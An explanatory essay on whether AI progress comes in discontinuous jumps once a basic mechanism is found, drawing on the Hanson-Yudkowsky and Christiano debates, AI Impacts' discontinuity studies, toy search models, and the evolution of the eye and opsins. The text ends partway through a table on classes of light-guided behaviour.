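# Whether AI progress comes in jumps once a basic mechanism is found

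## What it means for progress to come in jumps

Researchers who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether its progress comes in jumps. Some expect ability to rise in a few large steps, each following the discovery of a basic mechanism, meaning a component or method that later improvements build on. Others expect many small gains that add up to a steady curve. For example, two measures of ability could each rise by 10 points over ten years, one by 1 point a year and the other entirely in the tenth year. Someone who had watched the second measure for nine years would have had little reason to expect the jump.

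Both camps draw on the history of AI and on biological evolution, where the eye is the standard example of a complex organ that arose through simpler useful ones. Understanding the argument therefore requires a few terms from each field.

### Terms from biology and machine learning

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits spread through a population because their carriers leave more surviving offspring. New variants arise by mutation, a random change in the genes, and spread or die out depending on how well their carriers survive and reproduce at the time. A variant that would become useful only after ten further mutations spreads no faster because of that future use. A protein that reacts to light is an example of a basic mechanism in biology, since every later part of an eye depends on one.

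Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units with connections between them. Each connection has an adjustable number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. In training, an algorithm runs the network on examples, measures its errors, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The network's skills come from this process, and nobody programs them by hand. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a system. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, usually the next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on language models. Nearly all language models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and an obvious candidate for a basic mechanism in AI. A benchmark is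 a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems across years.

### Four separate claims

The claim that AI progress comes in jumps can mean any of four things. The discovery of a basic mechanism might itself be a discontinuity, which is a rise in a measure far above the level its earlier trend predicted for that date. The discovery might set off a burst, which is a run of quick gains, each of which may be small. It might cause a trend break, which is a lasting change in the rate of progress, with or without a jump in level. Or most progress might come from a few lumps, which are single advances that each supply a large share of all progress on some measure.

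Each of these can be true without the others, as four imaginary measures over 100 years show. In the examples with one key discovery, it comes in year 50.

| What happens | Points gained per year | Total after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| A discontinuity only | 1 for 49 years, 11 in year 50, then 1 for 50 years | 110 |
| A burst only | 1 for 50 years, 3 for the next 5 years, then 1 for 45 years | 110 |
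| A trend break only | 1 for 50 years, then 2 for 50 years | 150 |
| Lumps only | 0 for 19 years, then 20 in one year, five times over | 100 |

With the discontinuity, the measure is at 60 in year 50, when the old trend would have put it at 50. The old trend would not have reached 60 until year 60, so the advance came ten years early. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of technology, measures discontinuities this way, in years of past progress. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.) Ten years is a lot, but the advance supplied only 11 of the 110 points, so it is a weak example of a lump, and the pace afterwards is the same as before.

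With the burst, the discovery adds one ordinary point, and a string of small improvements adds 15 more over the next five years. From year 55 on, the values are identical to those with the discontinuity, so an observer with readings only from those later years could not tell which had occurred. A burst and a trend break are hard to tell apart early on, because they differ only in that the burst ends.

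The lumps are the odd case because the steps are large but still follow a trend. Five advances supply all the progress, and any lesser ideas people had in between added nothing. But the steps come at regular intervals, so the one in year 60 takes the measure to 60, where a line through the steps in years 20 and 40 would put it.

Lumps and discontinuities can also occur separately for reasons more specific to AI. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a wiki page that collects arguments about how many breakthroughs AGI requires, notes that researchers might find every important fact about intelligence early and still lack the computing power to run the result cheaply. One insight would then account for nearly all the progress, but the curve would rise smoothly as hardware got cheaper. A companion page, *Lumpiness*, describes the reverse case, in which most of many small insights barely improve the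 system, until one of them completes it and performance jumps. This could explain the nine flat years at the start of this section, if each year brought one idea of equal size and the machine worked only with all ten.

### How the answer depends on the measure

Progress toward the first atomic bomb came in many small steps when measured in ideas, but in a single jump when measured in explosive yield. A reader's comment on a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson points out that many small improvements went into the bomb, and that each of them alone left the maximum yield of a nuclear device at zero. Once the parts came together, the yield went from zero to the equivalent of 22 kilotons of TNT.

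A rise from zero is weak evidence of a jump, though, because every invention takes some count from zero to one. AI Impacts gives the example of the number of Xootr scooters in the world, which made infinitely many years of progress on the first day of production. The group excludes such cases and looks at measures that already had a history, reasoning that if a new thing matters, some older and broader measure should jump too.

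The atomic bomb brought a jump in explosive power. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by their power per kilogram, relative to TNT. Chemical explosives had improved slowly since gunpowder. Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki, came about 7,000 years earlier than an exponential trend through that history would predict, and other reasonable ways of drawing the trend still give more than 3,000 years. The analysis attributes the size of the jump to the large difference in energy between chemical and nuclear reactions, not directly to the chain reaction.

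The jump does not appear in the dollar cost of explosive power. In the same analysis, one more bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 prices. The average cost was about $111,000 per ton when the whole wartime project is spread over the nine bombs built by then. TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and ammonium nitrate, another common explosive, about $5,600 for the same energy. These figures are rough, and they make the older explosives look cheaper than they were because they cover only the material, not the finished weapon. Still, they give no sign that explosive power suddenly became cheap.

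AI Impacts gives a theoretical reason why performance might jump like this without a similar jump in value for money. In its hypothetical example, a gun is a hundred times more useful if its bullets fly just over 500 metres per second than just under. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times the old cost to cross that threshold. Bullet speed might then jump, while what a buyer gets for each dollar would hardly change. AI Impacts is unsure how well the evidence supports the argument in general, though it fits the bomb.

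AI progress can also be measured in many ways, and a jump in one measure may not show up in another. A new training method that halves the compute needed for a given score is an immediate jump in efficiency, but the best score on a benchmark may not move until somebody uses the saved compute to train a larger system. Test scores and usefulness can also diverge. The blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts an argument over GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Matthew Barnett observed that the GPT series had mostly continued the existing trend on one standard test of how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern answered that nobody could tell from this score at what value a model would stop being a toy and become useful. Both can be right, because Barnett was describing a test score and Gwern was describing what people could do with the model.

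Economic effects can lag even further. According to the same essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects regulators to delay products such as self-driving cars for so long that a great advance in ability might barely show in economic output. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that a sceptic can dismiss any smooth curve by saying that the real change is in something else. He offers to predict gradual change in whatever measure the sceptic names, whether jobs, revenue or benchmark scores. Asking the sceptic to name one seems fair, because a claim about jumps is very hard to test without a measure.

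### The main positions

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this question in 2008 on a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself very fast. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture, and that "architecture is mostly about deep insights". He used "insight" to mean a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did. Programmers with such insights into intelligence might gain a sudden advantage over those without them.

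Hanson replied that most useful tools need "thousands of small insights", which build up across a large community of makers and users. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 how computers could help people build better tools. Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Although it would be hard to have more of the key ideas any earlier, the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything.

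Hanson accepts that large insights exist. He thinks a few have wide scope and a great many have narrow scope, and that in most fields the small ones carry most of the value. In his later post he adds that one spectacular success in AI should not change this estimate much, just as one big earthquake should not change estimates of how earthquakes are distributed, although two in a row would count for more. He claims that AI research is about as lumpy as other research. *Lumpiness* raises the good question of whether ordinary lumpiness might already be enough for one team to leap ahead.

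Arguments for jumps often combine two different ideas. On the one-algorithm view, general intelligence rests on one or a few simple insights, so finding them would produce a jump. On the missing-part view, a small last component can make a nearly complete system suddenly work. *Secret sauce for intelligence* distinguishes the two and notes that the comparison most often cited for either, between humans and chimpanzees, could support both. AI Impacts doubts that simplicity would be enough to produce a jump, because people have invented many simple things and large discontinuities are still rare.

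In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) makes the best-known case since then for gradual change. He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already transform the world. He therefore predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now takes roughly 25 years to double, so even this "gradual" change would be extremely fast. Christiano argues against a jump past the intermediate speeds, but he has put the chance of a sudden takeoff at about one in three.

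Yudkowsky answers that precursors are easy to find and often irrelevant (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). One hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction in Chicago, there was a reactor that almost did. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their aeroplane, but not ones that flew 80% slower. His point is that a historian who looks for a step that seems continuous will find one in any development. Pointing to "slightly worse" versions is therefore not enough for Christiano's argument, which needs a precursor that comes years before the finished system and has a good part of its effect. Whether AI will have such a precursor is an empirical question.

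AI Impacts treats the question as open. None of the arguments it reviewed convinced the group that the chance of a large discontinuity in AI is higher than "the extremely low base rate for all technologies".

These positions are less directly opposed than the debates suggest, because they concern different claims. Hanson denies that AI progress is unusually lumpy, while Christiano denies that its practical effects will jump discontinuously. If a single insight turned out to account for most of AI's progress, but slowly falling hardware prices kept the growth in practical effects smooth, Hanson would be wrong and Christiano could still be right.

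### Why the shape of progress matters

Whether progress comes in jumps affects how much warning people get and how far one developer can get ahead of the others. If ability rises gradually, people can test systems that fall somewhat short of human level, learn how they fail, and involve governments before the stakes are at their highest. The drawback, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out, is that no one is in charge, so the outcome depends on the usual disorderly competition among companies and states. If ability jumps, safety methods have to be ready beforehand, without trial and error on anything similar, and whoever holds the first such system may have sole control of it.

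Whether one developer could pull far ahead depends on more than the size of the step. In the 2008 debate, Hanson argued that the gap between competitors widens when the quality of a design depends on a few crucial choices, and narrows when information leaks or competitors share technical standards. He thinks leaks and shared standards are the main reason the winners in farming and industry were far less dominant than the winner at the origin of life, when a single form of life seems to have eliminated every rival. So a discovery might give the world almost no warning and still leave no developer far ahead, if any laboratory can read about it the next day. If one company keeps the discovery secret, it could gain a long lead that doesn't show up on public benchmarks.

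## When small steps add up smoothly and when they produce a jump

Evolution and engineering both work by trying variants and keeping some of them. Whether these small steps produce a smooth rise or a jump depends mainly on how useful the unfinished versions are.

### A search for five parts

Suppose a machine needs five parts and each trial has a 1 in 100 chance of turning up the part the searcher wants. If each part stays in place once found, finding each one takes about 100 trials on average, or about 500 for all five. But if an incomplete set falls apart at once, all five parts have to turn up in the same trial. The chance of that is 1/100 to the fifth power, or 1 in 10 billion, so the search takes about 10 billion trials on average. At a million trials a day, the step-by-step search would take less than a minute and the all-at-once search about 27 years.

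Something as complicated as an eye can evolve because its simpler stages are useful and survive, as in the step-by-step search. In many real searches, though, some parts help on their own and others help only in combination. If three of five parts help on their own and the other two help only as a pair, finding the three takes about 300 trials and finding the pair takes about 10,000. A group of three that had to be found together would take a million. The number of trials therefore depends much less on the total number of parts than on how many must be found together before any of them helps.

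### Three payoff rules

These counts measure only how long a search takes. The shape of the progress curve depends on the payoff rule, which is how the parts determine the value of the whole. The table applies three payoff rules to a machine worth 100 points when complete.

| Finished parts | Parts add | Parts multiply | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 6.4 | 0 |
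| 3 | 60 | 16 | 0 |
| 4 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When parts add, each one adds 20 points to the machine's value. In the multiplying column, all five parts start at 40% of full quality, and engineers finish them one at a time. The machine's value is 100 times the product of the five qualities. In the last column, an incomplete machine is worth nothing.

Adding the parts gives a straight line, while multiplying them gives a curve that steepens. The last part brings 60 of the 100 points, which is a large lump but not a discontinuity, because each finished part multiplies the value by 2.5 and anyone who had noticed that pattern could have predicted the last step exactly. A forecaster who had drawn a straight line through the earlier values would have predicted far too small a rise. The lump shrinks if the parts can improve gradually. If each improvement raises the quality of one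 part by 10%, the same rise takes about 48 improvements, and the last of them adds only about 9 points.

The all-or-nothing column shows the jump that people with the missing-part view have in mind. The last part looks like a breakthrough, but any of the five would have produced the same jump if added last. Someone could have predicted the jump by counting finished parts, but not by measuring the machine's value. The frontier jumps only if the complete machine is far better than older machines that do the same job. If one of those already scores 90, the frontier moves only from 90 to 100.

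When the contributions of a system's parts multiply, a missing part counts as zero and the whole system fails. An electric car with a poor battery can still travel some distance, but it can't move without a battery. So a forecaster needs to know whether a poor version of each part is possible and worth having.

The structure of the payoffs also affects how hard the search is. *The computational complexity of progress*, a blog essay about a model of evolution by Artem Kaznatcheev, describes a bug whose body size and leg length affect its survival independently. A random mutation then has an even chance of helping, no matter how many traits the bug has. The essay contrasts this with a case where the workable combinations form a narrow, winding path. If each trait can go up, go down or stay the same, a bug with one trait has 2 possible moves, a bug with two has 8, and a bug with ten has 59,048,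 of which perhaps only one leads further along the path.

The difficulty arises only when a change that is useful in combination does nothing, or does harm, by itself. The essay attributes it to interactions between traits, which is too broad. Parts whose effects multiply also interact, since an improvement to one is worth more when the others are good, but every improvement still helps.

### Fitness valleys and the ways around them

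A fitness valley is a stretch of an evolutionary path where each partial version does worse than the starting point. For example, a half-evolved wing might be too weak to lift an animal off the ground but still slow it down when it runs. Animals with such wings would leave fewer offspring, so the wings would tend to disappear before they became useful for flying.

Evolution can get around a valley if a part is useful for something else first. Feathers probably kept animals warm long before they helped any animal fly. *The computational complexity of progress* traces a similar route to modern AI. Cheap processors made video games possible, players paid for better graphics, and manufacturers developed cheap graphics cards that do many calculations at once. Researchers later used those cards to train neural networks. In the five-part example, if four parts already exist because they have other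 uses, completing the machine takes only about 100 more trials. Reuse can therefore make a new ability appear abruptly.

Some inventions don't need such outside help. According to the same essay, the laser took a lot of difficult work, but each step followed from the previous one without depending on progress in an unrelated industry.

Another route is neutral drift, in which a variant that neither helps nor harms spreads or vanishes by chance. Suppose one of the two parts that help only as a pair has to come first. Once the searcher has it, each trial has a 1 in 10 chance of losing it and a 1 in 100 chance of finding the second part. The searcher will lose the first part about ten times before completing the pair, but the whole search takes only about 1,200 trials, compared with 10,000 if the two must appear together. Even a part that usually vanishes can therefore shorten the search a lot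 if it lasts a little while.

*The computational complexity of progress* describes simulations by Lin and colleagues in which virtual organisms reproduced more if one of their genes switched on and off in a regular rhythm. Populations started with gene circuits that produced no rhythm, so selection had nothing to act on, and they drifted at random until some came upon a circuit with a slight rhythm, which selection then improved. Random fluctuations in the circuits sped up the search, because organisms with the same genes behaved a little differently and so tried out nearby designs. A record of the rhythm in such a population would show a long flat stretch and then a burst, although no single mutation had to be large.

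A changed environment can also remove a valley by changing which changes are useful. Thick fur is a burden in a warm climate, but after the climate cools, every small increase in thickness helps. The same happens in engineering. Smartphones created a market for better lithium-ion batteries, and those batteries made it worthwhile to build electric scooters, which would have been heavy and weak with older ones.

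Because of these routes, a system that fails when any part is missing may still have developed gradually. A stone arch collapses if someone removes one stone, but builders can lay it stone by stone over a wooden support and then remove the support.

### Whether engineers can pay their way across

Engineers seem to have an advantage over evolution here, because a company can pay for versions that do not work yet. AI Impacts mentions half a word processor as an example of a useless precursor. A software firm will pay programmers to write that half because it expects to sell the whole, but evolution does not favor a useless half for what it could become. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the human brain in a passage reproduced in *Missing gear for intelligence*, a wiki page on the missing-part view. He says that in evolution the last change "can't literally be a 'missing gear'", since that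 would require an otherwise complete machine to have evolved around the gap.

But money alone doesn't help engineers much. If each trial costs $1,000, finding five parts one at a time costs about $500,000, finding two that must appear together costs about $10 million, and finding all five together costs $10 trillion. Being able to test a part by itself helps engineers more. A programmer can check that the spelling checker works, and keep it, before the rest of the word processor exists. The search then takes 500 trials, although customers get nothing until the end.

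Evolution generally keeps a part only if it is useful, or at least not too harmful. Engineers can keep a part just because it passes a test, so they can combine a short search with an all-or-nothing payoff, which is the combination that produces a jump. This weakens the argument from the eye to AI, because gradual evolution shows that complex things can come from small useful steps, but engineers can build them in other ways.

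Some people who expect jumps go further and argue that important inventions have to be leaps, because invention is a search among discrete designs. Many small mutations can lead from one organism to a very different one, and training changes a neural network's weights a little at a time. But no series of small alterations, they say, turns a carriage into an aeroplane, and nobody reached the atomic bomb by adjusting TNT.

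A leap in design may well occur without a leap in performance, because a new design often starts out worse than the old one. Suppose an old design scores 100 and gains 2 points a year, while a new one starts at 40 and gains 15. The new one takes the lead during the fifth year and ends that year at 115 points against 110. The old design would have reached 115 only two and a half years later, but from then on the best score rises by 15 points a year instead of 2. The switch therefore mainly changes the rate of progress, even though nothing connects the two designs.

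Another reply is that technology also faces selection at every stage, because users pay for what works now and investors look for signs of success. In a published transcript of a discussion with Ngo and colleagues, Christiano says that making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and that bigger returns attract more people to do it. A small idea with a large effect should therefore be rare in a big industry, since many people have already looked for one. He thinks the Wright brothers could get so far with so little help partly because an early aeroplane was worth almost nothing.

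Yudkowsky agrees that valuable things often take a lot of work, but he thinks Christiano's conclusion also requires that several groups invest, say, $10 billion before anyone invests $100 billion, and that the smaller sum already buys much of the benefit.

Both sides are arguing about how much a partial product earns. If it earns money, competition pushes developers to advance in small, useful steps. If it earns nothing, investors have to rely on forecasts, and their money may keep the work going without making the results any smoother. Christiano's argument for gradual progress is strongest for industries like today's AI, where companies already sell the intermediate versions.

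### When the missing part is small

*Missing gear for intelligence* describes a hypothetical AI that is useless for AI research at an IQ of 30 but can automate part of it at 35. The first project to reach 35 could pull ahead, even if its last improvement was minor. The page presents this as a payoff threshold, which is a more general idea than a missing part because the last improvement could be of any kind. In a simpler example from AI Impacts, boats improve steadily until one can reach the next island.

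AI Impacts gives the same answer as for its hypothetical gun, that the cost of crossing the threshold offsets the gain. *Missing gear for intelligence* asks whether this answer assumes that people know where the threshold is, and it seems to. Boatbuilders who know about the island will pay for a boat that can get there, but if nobody has seen the island, nobody will pay extra to reach it, and the first arrival will be a surprise. AI developers know roughly what they want, but they may not know how close they are to it.

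People can also supply abilities that a machine lacks, which makes an otherwise all-or-nothing product partly useful. AI Impacts points out that human drivers already use computers for navigation, so better navigation could be useful without a self-driving car. This should spread the gains out over time, though it doesn't work for every ability, since a human driver can't use a computer's reaction speed. If different tasks also require different levels of ability, the total gains can rise smoothly even though each task becomes possible suddenly.

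The best evidence for small missing parts may be the differences between people. *Missing gear for intelligence* quotes Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, on the mathematician John von Neumann. Dai reasons that von Neumann's brain must have had nearly the same architecture as a typical professor's, and that it could not have contained separate improvements to many modules. A few tweaks to an AI might therefore bring a similar gain, and a small project might find them first. The claim about architecture is plausible, but the one about modules is doubtful. Many small inherited advantages can combine in one person, and among billions of people a few will have an extraordinary number of them. The example also doesn't require an all-or-nothing rule. If the contributions of the parts multiply, and four parts are already excellent, improving the fifth can make an enormous difference.

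### Deutsch's jump to universality

The physicist David Deutsch uses the term "jump to universality" for a special case in which a small change makes a system able to do everything in some class. A review of his book *The Beginning of Infinity* on the website Fourmilab illustrates the idea with positional numbers, in which the value of a digit depends on its place. The largest basic Roman numeral is M, for 1,000, so writing a million takes a thousand Ms or a new symbol. With place values and a zero, a million takes seven digits, and the same ten symbols are enough for every larger whole number. The class has limits, since one third, for example, has no finite decimal form.

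The programmable computer is a closer comparison for AI. Charles Babbage began designing a machine to mechanise arithmetic in 1821, and this work led him to general-purpose computation, according to *Automatic Computation*, a history of his calculating engines. A simple calculating machine has its steps built into its gears, so it needs new gears for each new kind of task. A programmable machine follows a list of steps, and the next step can depend on the results so far. Giving it a new task only requires changing the list. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing*, Alan Turing argued in 1937 that a single machine of this kind could carry out any algorithm, meaning any procedure that precise instructions can specify.

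The jump here is in the range of tasks the machine can do. It does not add any faster, and somebody still has to write each program. Babbage never completed his general-purpose engine, and working general-purpose machines appeared only about a century later.

Deutsch thinks general intelligence may be similar. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he argues from the physics of computation that a general-purpose computer can reproduce whatever a brain does, given the right program and enough time and memory. He then argues that people differ in kind from apes because they can create new explanations. He reasons that the information behind this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, so the answer cannot be all that difficult. He finds it plausible that "just a single idea stands between us and the breakthrough",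 though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

The argument from physics shows at most that a suitable program exists, and it puts no limit on how long or slow that program might be. The argument from DNA is weaker than it looks, because even a tiny share of the genome contains millions of letters. A small genetic change can also enlarge an existing organ without adding anything like a new idea.

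The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that creating explanations is all-or-nothing. That is hard to reconcile with how much people vary. Many can follow the theory of relativity once somebody explains it, few could have invented it, and some never understand it. A defender of Deutsch could say that they all have the same basic ability and differ only in speed, memory and interest. But speed and memory strongly affect what an ability can achieve in practice, and they can improve gradually. The computers of the late 1940s were also universal, apart from their limited memory, but it took about fifty more years for a computer to beat the world chess champion in a match.

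Deutsch's position is also hard to test. He wrote in 2012 that the field had made no progress in six decades, which makes sense only if partial versions of general intelligence count for nothing. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he denies that anyone can test for AGI as they would test software, and says human thinking consists mainly in choosing motivations. If no test can detect general intelligence, no test can detect a jump in it. Universality offers a clear way for a small change to greatly widen the range of things machines can do, but it gives much less reason to expect a jump in how well or how cheaply they do them.

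### The one-algorithm view

Deutsch's single idea is one version of the one-algorithm view, which AI Impacts lays out as a more general argument. Its premise is that intelligence, or something close enough to it, is conceptually simple. AI Impacts lists some reasons people give for this. Evolution produced human intelligence relatively quickly. The mental operations needed to play the board game Go may be nearly all that many other intellectual tasks require, if a system can also navigate different contexts. And deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, might already be the simple method and need only hardware and adjustments.

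The next premise is that people discover simple things in few steps, perhaps in one. This is plausible, but something with a short description can still be hard to find. Someone guessing a five-digit code with no feedback may need up to 100,000 tries.

For a valuable discovery made in so few steps to cause a discontinuity, each step must also bring a huge advance. Whether it does depends on how well the first version works. If the method performs poorly until people have added faster hardware and many refinements, the discovery may start a burst or a trend break without causing a discontinuity.

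Finally, the discovery must still lie ahead. If deep learning is already the answer, as some suggest, the main discovery has already happened and what remains is mostly acquiring enough hardware. AI Impacts says people would traditionally expect that to bring continuous progress, though some argue that hardware could also cause a jump.

AI Impacts objects mainly to the inference from simplicity to a jump. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 200 of 1,000 inventions were simple and 10 of the 1,000 caused large discontinuities. Even if all 10 were simple, a simple invention would have only a 5% chance of causing one. Someone could reply that intelligence is far simpler for its value than any earlier invention, but AI Impacts says they would then need a stronger reason to believe it is such an exception. The group would find the view compelling if it saw strong evidence that intelligence is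 unusually simple, and if simple inventions turned out to cause discontinuities that earlier searches had missed.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, questions this use of history in the discussion that Christiano and colleagues published. Someone in 1800 who heard that new physics would allow a bomb to destroy a city would have needed to know the physics to work out the bomb's full power, because the past sizes of boats and buildings would not have been enough. He thinks the effects of general intelligence likewise depend on how it works, and that we can learn very little about them from the modest impact of the first steam engine.

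Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replies that he would start with a roughly 5% chance of a jump and change it if he learned something specific. New physics would be a good reason to do so, but he sees no comparable difference between the human brain and existing neural networks. This seems the right way to handle the base rate, because it allows for an exception but requires evidence for one. The reasons AI Impacts lists for thinking that intelligence is simple are too weak to serve as that evidence.

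## What the evolution of the eye shows

People who doubt evolution have long asked what use half an eye would be. Without the retina, the layer of light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye, the rest of a human eye would be useless for seeing. If every part depends on the others like this, an eye is useless until it is complete, and natural selection could hardly have built it one part at a time.

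"The eye to this day gives me a cold shudder," Charles Darwin wrote to the botanist Asa Gray in 1860 (quoted in The New York Times, 2026). The simpler eyes of living invertebrates reassured him. Some are just lumps of pigment that detect light, and others are cups with no lens. *Evolution of the vertebrate eye* (Lamb, Collin and Pugh, 2007) summarises his reasoning that the difficulty of explaining how the eye evolved goes away if there were gradations that animals inherited and that were useful to them.

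Each ancestor's eye was a complete organ rather than half of a modern one. A lensless cup gave a crude image, and a lens later improved it. Modern eyes fail without a retina because the lens evolved in animals that already had a retina. Darwin had a good argument that the eye could have evolved gradually, but he could not say which changes had come in which order.

### Nilsson and Pelger's calculation

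By the 1990s the argument had moved on to how long an eye would take to evolve. According to The New York Times, creationists argued that it would take many billions of years, longer than life has existed on Earth. This annoyed Dan-Eric Nilsson, a neurobiologist at Lund University in Sweden, and he and his colleague Susanne Pelger worked out their own estimate. They published it in 1994 as *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*.

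They started with a flat patch of tissue in three layers: a transparent protective layer on top, light-sensitive cells in the middle and dark pigment underneath. They then looked for changes in shape that would improve the patch's resolution, meaning how finely it can separate light from different directions.

A flat patch of light-sensitive cells has almost no resolution, because each cell receives light from everywhere above it. If the patch sinks into a pit, the rim shades some cells from light on one side, and each cell receives light from a narrower range of directions as the pit deepens. Past a certain depth, narrowing the opening improves resolution more than deepening the pit further. The pit then works like a pinhole camera, in which light from each point of the scene reaches only a small spot at the back.

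But a smaller hole lets in less light, so the image gets dimmer as it gets sharper. A lens solves this problem by gathering light through a wide opening and bending it to a point. In Nilsson and Pelger's sequence, the clear tissue that fills the cup slowly becomes denser with protein, most of all in the middle, so it bends light more strongly there than at the edge. Biologists call this a graded lens. Even a very weak one sharpens the image slightly, so a lens can evolve without crossing a fitness valley.

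Nilsson and Pelger counted 1,829 steps on the path from the flat patch to a focused eye much like a fish's. Each step changes one length, width or protein density by 1%, so doubling a length takes about 70 steps.

| Change | Steps of 1% | Generations (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| The flat patch sinks into a half-sphere | 538 | 107,000 |
| The opening narrows | 495 | 98,500 |
| A lens forms and comes into focus | 796 | 158,500 |
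| Whole path | 1,829 | 364,000 |

The generations come from a standard formula that animal breeders also use to predict how fast a trait responds to selection:

R = h² × i × V × m

Here m is the present average size of some structure and R is how much that average changes in one generation. The heritability, h², is the share of the differences between individuals that passes to their offspring, and Nilsson and Pelger set it at 0.5. They set V, the amount of variation, at 0.01, so a typical individual differs from the average by about 1%. The selection intensity, i, measures how far the average of the individuals that reproduce differs from the average of the whole population. A value of 0.01 means that it is higher by only a hundredth of the typical difference between individuals.

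Multiplying the three values gives 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005. A structure therefore grows by 0.005% per generation, so a pit one millimetre deep would get 50 millionths of a millimetre deeper. At that rate a 1% step takes about 199 generations, because 1.00005 raised to the power of 199 is about 1.01. The 1,829 steps then take about 364,000 generations.

Together, the steps multiply to a factor of about 80 million, or about 26 doublings. These doublings are shared among many separate parts of the eye, whereas such a large change in a single length would be absurd.

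Nilsson and Pelger called the estimate pessimistic because they chose low values for variation and selection and let only one part change at a time. At one generation a year, which is common for small sea animals, the path takes less than 400,000 years. Animals with good eyes first appear in the fossil record roughly 540 million years ago, and the time since then would be enough to complete the path about 1,500 times. With selection ten times weaker, it would still take under 4 million years. Nilsson told The New York Times that the figure is "not precise in any way at all", but a rough figure is enough to answer the creationists' claim about time.

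Nilsson and Pelger laid out a path on which every step improves resolution, measured its length, and divided that by a speed of evolution. Gregory (2008) points out in *The Evolution of Complex Organs* that this was not a computer simulation of evolution, although popular accounts often call it one. In a simulation, virtual animals would mutate at random, and their eyes might get stuck or develop in an unexpected direction. Nilsson and Pelger showed that a path of small useful steps exists and that selection could follow it quickly, but they did not test whether random mutation would find it.

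The calculation also assumes that light-sensitive cells, pigment and nerves that can use a better image already exist, that every part varies in the needed direction, and that sharper vision always helps. The New York Times points out that the model covers only the shape of the eye, although new proteins also had to appear, some to absorb light and others to bend it. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application*, a conference abstract, reports that varying the model's assumptions gave preliminary support for the original result, and lists the focus on geometry as a possible limitation. The model therefore leaves out the origin of the basic mechanism, which is where someone who believes in jumps would look first.

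### The protein that detects light

All animal vision relies on opsins, a family of proteins in the membranes of light-sensitive cells. Each opsin holds retinal, a small molecule made from vitamin A. When retinal absorbs a photon, it changes from a bent shape to a straight one, which activates the opsin. The opsin then activates a G-protein, which controls an enzyme. The enzyme changes the amount of a small messenger molecule inside the cell, which opens or closes channels for charged particles and changes the cell's voltage. Other nerve cells can respond to this change.

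Most of this chain probably existed before any animal could see. Opsins belong to a large family of receptor proteins, and nearly all the others respond to chemicals, such as hormones, smells and tastes. *The evolution of eyes and visually guided behaviour* (Nilsson, 2009) notes that an opsin still behaves like a chemical receptor, except that light produces the chemical change it responds to. The genetic evidence available to Nilsson indicated that sponges lack opsins but have other members of the family. The first opsin was therefore probably a modified chemical receptor connected to a signal chain that cells already used. This resembles the previous section's search for five parts, in the case where four of them already exist for other reasons.

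The first opsin was probably not very good. Full sunlight delivers about 10 million photons per second to each square micrometre (a millionth of a square millimetre), and a straightened retinal molecule can't respond again until it bends back, which it does only very slowly without help. Animals had also inherited older light-sensing proteins, the cryptochromes, from their single-celled ancestors. Cryptochromes recover at a reasonable rate without help, and Nilsson concludes that they would have recovered faster than the first opsin.

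He reconstructs what happened next from the family tree of opsins. A cell sometimes copies a gene by accident, which leaves one copy free to change while the other keeps doing the old job. After one such duplication, a copy of the opsin gene evolved into an enzyme that uses light to bend retinal back. A later duplication produced opsins that could do both jobs. He suggests that animals came to see with opsins and not cryptochromes because opsins may have given a faster and stronger signal, or responded better to the green light that travels furthest through coastal water.

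Nobody can measure how the first opsin performed, so this is a reconstruction. If it is roughly right, the basic mechanism was more like the new design in the previous section, which starts out worse than the old one but has more room to improve. Its arrival did not cause a sudden jump in how well animals sensed light.

Proteins also change in discrete steps, unlike the shape of an organ. A mutation replaces a whole building block of a protein, and a duplication copies a whole gene. The depth of an eye cup depends on many genes with small effects, so it varies almost continuously between individuals. The smooth curve in Nilsson and Pelger's model comes from this nearly continuous variation. A protein can still improve gradually through many mutations, but some of them may have large effects.

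### Four classes of light-guided behaviour

An eye helps an animal survive only if the animal acts on the information. Nilsson therefore describes the evolution of eyes by what they allowed animals to do, and divides these uses into four classes.

| What the animal senses | What it needs in addition | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | An efficient light-sensitive protein | Set its body clock, judge its depth in water |
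| Direction of light | Dark pigment on one side of the cell | Swim towards or away from light, stay upright |
| A coarse image | Several cells facing different ways, with folded membranes | Find a suitable habitat, avoid obstacles |
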